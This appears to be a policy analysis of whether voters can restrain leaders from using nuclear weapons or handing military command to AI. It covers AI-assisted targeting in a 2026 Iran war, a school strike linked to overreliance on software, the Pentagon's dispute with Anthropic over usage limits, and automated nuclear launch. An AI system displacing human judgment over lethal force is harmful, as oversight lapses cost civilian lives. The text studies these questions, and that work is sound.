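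If officials are more reluctant than voters to use nuclear weapons, public opinion is not restraining them. Combined with the experiment on the Iranian scenario, this gap suggests that public opinion could push a government towards using nuclear weapons. Some officials with doubts would drop their objections when they learned that the public approved. The generals and civilians who resisted nuclear use in Korea and Vietnam might have found it harder to do so if presidents could have shown them that a large majority was in favour.

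Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) uses wargames to study officials' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Participants play the governments in an imagined crisis and make a series of decisions. Officials in these games avoided using nuclear weapons. A game is more demanding than a questionnaire because players must deal with the consequences of their earlier choices and respond to an opponent. Players also cannot lose an election for launching a nuclear strike, so their restraint suggests that officials can hold back without any threat from voters. Public opinion could still have some influence, since players may bring their assumptions about voters into the game.

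Wargames and surveys don't put real soldiers at risk. Losses in war can change minds in a way that a written scenario may not, as they seem to have done over poison gas in 1945. Peacetime experiments may therefore overstate how reluctant officials would be after months of heavy casualties, and how much public opposition they would face.

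## The 2026 Iran war and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using products from Anthropic, an AI company that had refused to let the military use its models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and American forces chose targets with the help of software that reportedly included Anthropic's model, Claude.

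Americans could therefore hear their government and a supplier argue about the limits of military AI while their country was using it in a war. But the military part of the argument was about weapons that select targets by themselves. The AI that American forces are known to have used in Iran was decision support, which proposes targets for officers to accept or reject.

### AI-supported targeting in Iran

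The main system was the Maven Smart System, a program made by the software company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources. In 2024, American forces in the Middle East were already feeding it data from 179 sources, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes how officers can plan a strike in it by clicking and dragging, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes. Newspaper reports summarised in The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* said that Claude ran inside Maven.

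O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Defense One (2026) reports that Pentagon policy still required humans to select every target. Before a strike, specialists matched targets with weapons, a lawyer advised the commander on the likely consequences, and planners turned the list of targets into orders. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, said that AI helped his staff analyse data in seconds but that a human always made the final decision (Harding, 2026, *AI at war in Iran*).

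A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, though officers could have spent longer on each because many worked at once and had probably prepared some of the targets before the war. The pace helps explain why Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, feared that people would rely too much on the system. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes Amaral's warning and adds that errors become more likely as officers get less time to review each target.

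### The strike on a school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children.

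In September officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike on the Iranian school, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Erfan (2026) summarises Bloomberg's investigation in a newsletter hostile to Trump, but the headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, overstates the officials' finding.

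Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI. Public information and newer satellite images showed a school with its own walls and entrance, but reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was a military target. The military also missed a note identifying the site as a school, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on *Los Angeles Times* reporting.

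These accounts are compatible. The mistake probably began with old records that people had failed to update, and AI then helped the military act on those records faster than anyone checked them. American forces had made such mistakes in earlier wars. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with the 2015 attack on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike there that killed ten civilians.

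Trump publicly blamed Iran for the Minab strike before the American investigation was finished. The Pentagon opened that investigation in March and interviewed service members who had taken part, but had not released the results by July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not published them on 23 October, 11 days before the midterm elections.

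Voters therefore knew about the strike and had heard that AI might be partly responsible, but they had no official account to judge. Without one, officials could attribute the decision to a human while critics attributed it to AI.

### Opposition to the war

Support for the war was still falling in late November, according to O'Connor, and Trump and Vice President JD Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to their party's losses on 3 November. Disapproval had not ended the conflict by then, and Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Trump, who could not run again, had repeatedly declared victory, which may have been meant to reassure voters but was not a concession to them.

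There is also no sign that public disapproval changed how American forces chose targets. They had carried out 5,500 strikes by the eleventh day, when the deaths in Minab were already known, and they continued to strike at a high rate. After the *Los Angeles Times* report, the Pentagon announced a programme for agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little supervision. Some targeting experts thought more automation would reduce errors, for example by checking each target against public maps.

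People who turned against the war did not necessarily object to its methods. They could have opposed its cost, length or purpose, as many Americans did in Korea. In a survey that began in January, before the war, Jungherr and colleagues found Americans fairly comfortable with AI that identifies targets for air strikes. The school strike might have changed some minds about such AI, but falling support for the war as a whole cannot show whether it did.

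### What Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

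Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the two bans. The company thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might do. It also thought AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. Better technology could remove the first objection, but the second would remain until the law changed.

Neither ban appears to cover software that suggests targets to an officer. Amodei said that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations, and its terms already let the Pentagon use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence. Even if the Pentagon had accepted both bans, it could have used Claude in Maven much as it did. Anthropic also could not see what the military typed into Claude and had no technical way to enforce its terms.

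Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk unless it accepted all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February. That label lets the government exclude suppliers who might compromise its systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February.

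### The Pentagon's reasons

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, set out its case in a four-page memorandum. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and wrote that the company had sought a role in approving operational decisions. According to Michael's later account, Anthropic's leaders said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them for permission to make an exception to one of the bans.

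Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports linked the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection to that use.

A commander has good reason to worry about a supplier who might withdraw a tool in the middle of a battle, but the evidence that Anthropic could do this was weak. In the California case, nobody disputed that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. However, the military would eventually want newer versions, which Anthropic would train.

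### The measures against Anthropic and the court rulings

Trump's order of 27 February gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase out Claude. Hegseth announced the same day that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. In early March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

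| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court in San Francisco | Temporarily blocks the designation under the first law |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington | Refuses to suspend the designation under the second law |
| 27 August | District court in San Francisco | Strikes down the first designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors |
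| 25 September | Appeals court in Washington | Upholds the second designation by two votes to one |

The rulings differ partly because they concern different laws. The first law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, found no evidence that Anthropic would do so, and concluded that the government had punished the company for criticising it. Lin pointed out that on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

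The second law, from 2018, is broader. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, held that it covers anyone who may manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Katsas accepted that Anthropic probably had noble intentions but thought them irrelevant. He also wrote that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and make important operations fail (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)).

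The judges also disagreed about the government's motive. Katsas thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor who openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

The September ruling left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon work. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court probably would.

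### What other companies accepted

Elon Musk's company xAI quickly agreed to supply its model, Grok, without restrictions, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work around the time Anthropic lost its place. OpenAI said its agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

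The contract language OpenAI published was weaker than those limits suggest. It restricted autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and Lawfare notes that the relevant policy is a Pentagon directive that Hegseth could rewrite. OpenAI's contract therefore limited the Pentagon's later decisions much less than Anthropic's terms did, although a reader of OpenAI's announcement might have thought the two companies had insisted on the same limits.

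### Whether public attention changed either side's position

Both sides appealed to the public. Amodei published a long essay and gave an interview to the *New York Times*, and Hegseth said publicly that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Amodei and Michael wrote to each other privately about the "noise" in the press, and neither cited a poll in the exchanges Lin described.

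Publicity seems to have made the Pentagon less willing to compromise. In his memorandum, Michael cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press as one reason the company had become a greater risk, and Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of the company. Anthropic had made its main concessions during the negotiations. After the dispute became public, it kept its two remaining bans, even though it said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business.

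The government softened in practice, apparently because it wanted Anthropic's technology. In April the company announced Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that by May the administration was defending the designation in court while working out how to adopt Mythos.

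### Elected officials or a supplier

Hegseth argued that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives." Voters cannot remove Amodei, and a supplier able to impose popular limits could also impose unpopular ones. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *What the Trump-Anthropic fight reveals about US policy*, compared Anthropic to an aircraft maker that sells a fighter with a list of things the buyer may not bomb, but accepted that a private company may choose its customers.

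Anthropic agreed that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions, but claimed that it could decline to sell Claude for two purposes. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Lin also held that the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else. On this view, a company's refusal deprives the voters' representatives only of that company's product.

A company's refusal is easier to accept when the military has good alternatives. If one company's model is much better than the others, that company's refusal can limit what an elected government is able to do. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers, but the six-month transition and the interest in Mythos suggest that Anthropic was not easy to replace.

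Hegseth's argument also depends on voters knowing what their government does. The public would probably not have heard of the "all lawful uses" clause if Anthropic had signed it quietly. A supplier that refuses in public can therefore help voters hold officials to account, much as dissenting insiders do in Saunders's description of decisions about war. Severe penalties discourage such refusals. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

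### What each possible brake did

The next national election came eight months after the first strikes. Voters could punish Trump's party then, but neither the election nor the polls before it gave them a separate choice about AI targeting.

Members of Congress mostly asked questions. In March, Senator Elissa Slotkin urged scrutiny of how humans checked intelligence from AI, and Representative Jill Tokuda called for a full and impartial review (Ground News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in war against Iran*). At a hearing in Washington on 16 September, critics warned that AI targeting might move faster than people could verify it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). None of this obliged the military to slow down. In 1973, by contrast, Congress stopped the bombing of Cambodia by refusing to fund it.

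The courts considered how the government had treated a company, not whether the military could use AI to choose targets. The war also made the Washington court cautious. In April it refused to suspend the designation after weighing Anthropic's financial losses against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

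Anthropic is the only one of the companies known to have accepted heavy losses rather than drop its limits. Some OpenAI and Google employees supported it in court in their personal capacities, but both companies continued to seek or hold military work. Even if Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of autonomous weapons, the Pentagon could still use a supplier with looser terms.

Retired senior officers and former heads of the armed services also filed a brief on Anthropic's side. Serving officers had more direct power because they reviewed targets before each attack and could reject them. They may have rejected many that the public never heard about. Their review failed in Minab, and the staff cuts that Bloomberg's sources described had left the military with fewer people to catch such mistakes.

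## Whether voters could stop leaders handing command to AI

During the war with Iran, the American commander in the region said that AI helped find targets but a human always made the final decision about what to attack. A government hands command to AI when it lets a system make decisions that an officer would otherwise make. It can do this openly, by fielding a weapon that attacks without further approval. It can also do this in practice, when officers have so little time that they accept whatever the software recommends.

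### Three kinds of delegation

Voters get the most warning of a new autonomous weapon, provided the government announces it. In June 2026 a Senate committee put a command for autonomous systems into its defence bill, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in early October, and two months later an internal memo set deadlines for organising it, as Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). People who dislike such weapons therefore have something specific to oppose.

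Voters may first have to argue about whether a weapon counts as autonomous. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what the term means. A homing missile, for example, steers itself, but usually towards a target that a pilot chose. A government could describe a new weapon as merely automated, or as supervised because someone can switch it off, and experts would disagree about whether the description was fair.

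Decision support is harder for voters to judge, because an officer still officially approves each target. That approval can become a formality without anyone deciding that it should. Even an officer with enough time to check each target may trust the computer too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

The third kind is machine control of nuclear launch. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter, which used sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the country's leaders, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker. The officer still made the final decision, so Dead Hand resembled Eisenhower's secret advance permission to his commanders, but a fully automated system would have no such officer.

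| Condition | Announced autonomous weapon | Decision support with nominal approval | Automated nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters know | Yes | Probably not until something goes wrong | Yes, if the leader wants an enemy to fear it |
| Voters object | Moderately, and less if it protects soldiers | Not much, as long as they think a human decides | Probably |
| They can punish in time | Sometimes, because development takes years | Seldom | Only before anyone switches it on |
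| The leader perceives the objection | Yes | Only as a general wish for human control | Probably |
| The objection outweighs the military gain | Less likely once a rival has the weapon | Unlikely in the middle of a campaign | Likely, unless the leader badly needs a threat to work |

### Delegation without an announcement

Voters may never notice leaders handing command to AI, which is the main reason to expect little restraint from them. In June 2026 Trump told the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to Weaver's *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (2026). The order was public, but most of the changes that follow such an order are not. A software update can make a targeting program propose more targets or show less of the evidence for each one. Rules about who must check what are often classified. Staff cuts can shorten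 each review without any new rule.

The Pentagon is also trying to write software faster. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reported that its guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September. More frequent updates would give outsiders less chance to examine each one. The antiwar movement of 1969 could choose a date and ask people to march against a war they had all heard of, but opponents of a shorter review time would have no such event to organise around.

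The law professor Ashley Deeks calls the combination of official secrecy and AI a double black box. The public already sees little of how the government makes national security decisions, Deeks explains in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, a summary of the 2025 book of the same name. If those decisions rely on AI whose reasoning even its users cannot follow, officials do not fully understand them either. Congress has few expert staff to investigate, and courts usually defer to the president on national security.

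In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of the book, Patel (2025) writes that members of Congress may not learn why an AI-powered weapon failed, how much autonomy it had or whether it contributed to civilian deaths. They may therefore not know which incidents to investigate. Voters are unlikely to learn these things if Congress does not.

Deeks wants Congress to regulate high-risk AI in national security by statute and to require reports on its use, as it does for covert operations. Patel supports more reporting but thinks it would be harder for AI. A covert operation is a single event, whereas a targeting system may run day and night and influence thousands of decisions, so Congress would have to specify which decisions it wanted reported.

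Voters also need to know whom to punish. After a mistaken strike, officials can point to the officer who approved the target, the commander who set the pace, the analysts who supplied old data or the company that built the software. Deeks expects AI to make it harder to assign fault. The competing accounts of the school strike in Minab suggest this has already begun.

### Casualties, rivals and beliefs inside the military

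Fear of public opinion can even encourage delegation. Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald studied how the United States came to own its unmanned weapons, which include drones, missiles, mines and torpedoes. In the first episode of the Hoover Institution podcast based on their 2025 book, *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, they recall interviewing marines who did not trust unmanned aircraft to strike close to their own troops. One marine told the others that they might not like it, "but unmanned is inevitable."

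Schneider and Macdonald reject this view. Technology alone does not explain why the Air Force, a service run by pilots, led the adoption of drones, or why the United States did so little to improve its mines. In their account, the weapons that the country bought depended on what people in the armed services believed. According to Coventry's 2026 review of *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, three influences mattered most:

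- a belief that technology advances in sudden revolutions, which reward whoever moves first
- a belief that the American public will not tolerate casualties, so that removing soldiers from the battlefield frees leaders to act
- each service's sense of its own identity and traditions

The belief that public support collapses when soldiers die is a form of anticipated reaction, but it pushes leaders towards unmanned weapons. It may be partly wrong, since support for the missions in Lebanon and Somalia did not automatically collapse when soldiers died, but an officer who believes it will still see an unmanned weapon as a solution to a political problem. Coventry criticises the book for leaving out the CIA, which pioneered the use of the Predator drone, so the argument about the services' identities may not hold for intelligence agencies.

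Soldiers can be removed from danger and still make the decisions, as when the pilot of a Predator sits far from the battlefield but chooses when to fire. Replacing that pilot with AI would save few American lives directly. It could save more indirectly, by letting a force react faster to incoming missiles or control more drones than it has pilots for. Any drop in casualties would make voters less likely to turn against a war. Nixon, for example, reduced American deaths in Vietnam long before Congress stopped him from bombing Cambodia.

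In Horowitz's experiments, Americans were more willing to develop autonomous weapons if other countries were doing so. Patel, following Deeks, suggests that legislators may also have little interest in overseeing military AI, because both parties think it will determine who wins a new cold war with China. A president could therefore answer critics by saying that an enemy already lets machines decide, and voters would seldom be able to check whether this was true.

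Schneider and Macdonald add that advocates of a weapon often have to wait for a war or political crisis to get it adopted. The 2026 war may have been such an opportunity. Trump's order to speed up AI and Hegseth's proposal for a new command both came within eight months of the first strikes on Iran, though the timing does not prove the war caused them.

### Automated launch and nuclear threats

Leaders have an unusual reason to automate nuclear weapons. A threat to use them against a country that can strike back is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be close to suicide. If a computer will launch the weapons as soon as its sensors detect a certain event, the enemy can no longer count on the leader having second thoughts. Political scientists compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and one throws the steering wheel out of the window to show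 that he can't swerve.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether such a threat would work in *Delegating Destruction*. British participants imagined that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030, and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin kept the decision to launch. In the other, he announced that AI would launch automatically when Russia's warning systems detected a NATO attack. Intelligence agencies confirmed the order in both versions.

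Each member of the public read one version, while the members of parliament read both.

| Participants | Estimated chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO attacked | Willingness to defy the threat | Perceived risk of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens, September 2023 | 12 percentage points higher with automation | Lower. Strong opposition to defying Putin rose from 10.9 to 20 percent | 13 points higher |
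| About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | Higher | Slightly lower, but possibly by chance | Higher |
| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | About 39 percent in both versions | 9 points lower | No clear difference |

The first survey included an explicit statement that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. The later two left it out, which may explain why the second group of citizens was less affected.

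Automation made members of parliament more willing to back down, even though it didn't make them think an attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. Members may have felt less certain of their estimates when a computer was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it, and may have preferred not to take the risk. Or they may have thought they could justify retreat to British voters more easily because the threat was unprecedented.

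A leader who wants to take territory could therefore benefit from automating a nuclear threat, and the benefit would come during the crisis itself. The first survey also suggested that automation might have few drawbacks for the leader. Citizens who read about the automated threat were no more likely than the others to want higher military spending, perhaps because any nuclear threat would have alarmed them. But Schwartz and Horowitz think the incentive is limited, because the automated threat did not seem more credible to politicians. A real enemy would also have to work out whether the system was switched on.

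None of these surveys asked people whether they want their own government to automate its weapons. The public's greater fear of accidents suggests that many would object. Voters would also have a good chance of hearing about the plan, because an automated launch system deters only enemies who know about it. Automated launch therefore meets the first condition more easily than a quiet change to targeting software. A leader might still keep voters from knowing for sure by hinting at such a system without confirming it.

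Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave commanders authority to launch nuclear weapons in some circumstances, according to *Out of the Loop* (2025), an earlier version of Schwartz and Horowitz's study. American voters either tolerated this or did not know about it. Giving that authority to a machine would probably be harder to defend in public. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not pass it on. If launch had been automated, nobody could have stepped in that way.

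### How voters could still matter

About eight in ten Americans favoured human control in the AP-NORC poll of October 2026, and politicians appear to have noticed. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), Democrats wrote most of the rules on autonomous weapons in the Senate's defence bill, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them into the basic text. It is unclear whether the Republicans were responding to voters or agreed with the rules anyway.

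AI was also prominent in the midterm elections that November. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, which have little to do with war. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, by the publication Transformer, AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The article also reports that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well and that strong legislation had become much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it.

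The elections therefore gave politicians a reason to look tough on AI companies, but did not clearly show what voters want done about weapons. They may still have some effect if politicians anticipate how voters will react. A member of Congress who has just watched opponents of regulation lose may not want to defend autonomous weapons in 2028.

Public objections have sometimes changed what security agencies do with AI, and Patel notes that Deeks's book describes two such cases. Deeks also thinks people can influence secret systems indirectly, by objecting to similar products they can see. Companies such as Google and OpenAI sell to the public as well as to the government, and may avoid building what their customers dislike. Patel doubts that companies will restrain the government, since they promote AI as a national security necessity. Anthropic is an exception, but its refusal to drop its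 limits was costly.

In 1973, Congress used its control of spending to end the bombing of Cambodia. Restricting AI this way would be harder. Congress could describe the bombing in a sentence, and everyone could see whether it had stopped. Reviewing targets too quickly has no budget of its own to cut, and the software that makes it possible also does useful work. Members might also fear that voters would blame them for soldiers' deaths if they cut off a targeting system during a war, as members feared over Vietnam while American troops were there.

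Lawmakers are currently spending more on drones. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $92 billion above the administration's request for critical areas that include munitions and drone technology. But Congress can attach conditions to its money without cutting off a system. Field (2026) reports in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the Senate's defence bill would restrict some officials' travel until they met set objectives. Field thinks both chambers' bills reflect an effort to check the Pentagon after disputes, including one over the Iran war. Congress could use similar conditions to obtain records of how officers review targets.

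A visible failure might turn general unease into a demand for change. In civil aviation, regulators around the world grounded Boeing's 737 MAX after an automated control system caused two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019. But independent investigators publish what went wrong in air crashes, while the Pentagon investigates its own strikes. The Minab strike led to hearings and demands for answers, but to no known limit on AI targeting. A massacre by a weapon that plainly had no human in control would be harder to explain away, and might have a much stronger effect.

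### Which rules a wartime government could drop

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and sets up a review process for new weapons. Patel criticizes it for not defining "appropriate" or settling who would be responsible for a violation of the laws of war. A secretary of defense can rewrite the directive without asking Congress. In a war, the secretary might not need to rewrite it, because a few seconds of human attention could count as appropriate when missiles are incoming.

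Congress has gone slightly further on nuclear weapons, with a statement of American policy but not a prohibition. In its defence act for fiscal 2025, it declared that AI should not compromise the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders.

The Senate committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would add a ban on using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting, so AI could still suggest where to strike.

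For other weapons, the bill would put the directive's review process into law and specify what human judgment requires. According to the Arms Control Association, operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect data on failures and near misses. These records could make it easier to assign blame, although voters would benefit only if someone released them. The bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Testing would depend on an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two thirds.

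The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9. The House passed its defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212, mostly along party lines, as Williams reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (2026). By mid-October the Senate's version had not gone beyond the committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). A week later, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong rules in the final act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

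International commitments are weaker. Schwartz and Horowitz write that the United States, China, Britain and France have made some public commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but Russia has not. Patel reports that the United States has firmly opposed efforts to ban full autonomy in other weapons, and that even countries in favour of a ban have made only vague promises.

| Rule | State in late 2026 | What a wartime government would have to do to escape it |
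|---|---|---|
| International pledges on nuclear control | Made by four nuclear powers, not by Russia | Announce a change, or break the pledge quietly |
| Directive 3000.09 | The 2023 version remained in place in the summer | Sign a new version, or interpret "appropriate" loosely |
| Policy statement on AI and nuclear orders | Enacted for fiscal 2025 | Argue that a new system is consistent with it |
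| Senate committee's rules on autonomous weapons | Not known to be law | If enacted, persuade Congress to change them, or interpret "human judgment" loosely |
| Senate committee's ban on AI launch decisions | Not known to be law | If enacted, persuade Congress to repeal it, or openly or secretly break the law |

Even a statute might not restrain a president. Nixon signed a law that called for a withdrawal date from Vietnam and announced that it did not bind him. But a clear ban would help voters in a way that a pledge does not, because government lawyers and inspectors could identify a violation, and an official who reported one to Congress would not have to persuade anyone that the practice was wrong. The ban on launch decisions is clear enough for this. The term "human judgment" is less clear, because an officer who glances at a screen has arguably exercised some.

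### A commander shortens the review

Suppose the United States is at war with a country that fires missiles at American bases from trucks, which drive away within minutes. An AI system finds the trucks in drone and satellite images, and one of ten officers spends five minutes checking each proposed target before anyone attacks it. Together the officers can check 120 targets an hour. Too many trucks escape, so the commander limits each check to 15 seconds, which lets the officers check 2,400 targets an hour.

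Suppose also that 20 of every 1,000 proposed targets are misidentified, such as a lorry that is actually carrying food. If the officers catch 15 of these mistakes when they have five minutes but only two when they have 15 seconds, mistaken attacks rise from five to 18. The system is just as accurate as before, and a human still approves every strike. To an outsider, the 18 mistakes would look like the result of bad intelligence.

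| Time | What happens | What a voter could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The commander gives the order | Nothing. Only the staff and some superiors know |
| Days 2–9 | Attacks on trucks increase | The number of strikes, if the Pentagon publishes it |
| Day 10 | A strike kills 60 people at a market | The deaths, and an assurance that a human approved the target |
| Week 4 | The missile campaign ends | That it succeeded in reducing attacks on American bases |
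| Months later | An officer talks to a reporter, or an investigator publishes a report | That officers had 15 seconds for each target |
| Up to two years after the order | Americans vote in a national election | How the candidates defend or criticise the whole war |

Voters could object to the order only after learning of the 15 seconds for each target, and by then the campaign would be over. A long delay in disclosure is plausible, since almost eight months after the Minab strike the Pentagon had still not published its findings. A leak on the second day would let voters object during the campaign, because the figure is easy to understand and a newspaper could print it at once. But the government would answer that every minute of delay gave the enemy time to fire again, and some voters would probably agree.

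The president might also not know about the shorter review. Johnson learned how far his officers had gone with nuclear planning for Khe Sanh partly because the subject reached the press. Fear of the voters cannot restrain a president who has not heard of the change, and the commander who ordered it does not stand for election. The commander might still worry about public opinion, as the officers in Lin-Greenberg's study did, but probably less than about the missiles.

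Voters would have a better opportunity before the war, while Congress was deciding what the military must record and report. The Senate committee's bill would require records of the data and logic behind each target, but the Arms Control Association's description of the bill does not mention recording how long an officer spent looking at each one. If the law also required the Pentagon to record that time and report it to Congress every week, members could learn of the commander's order during the campaign.
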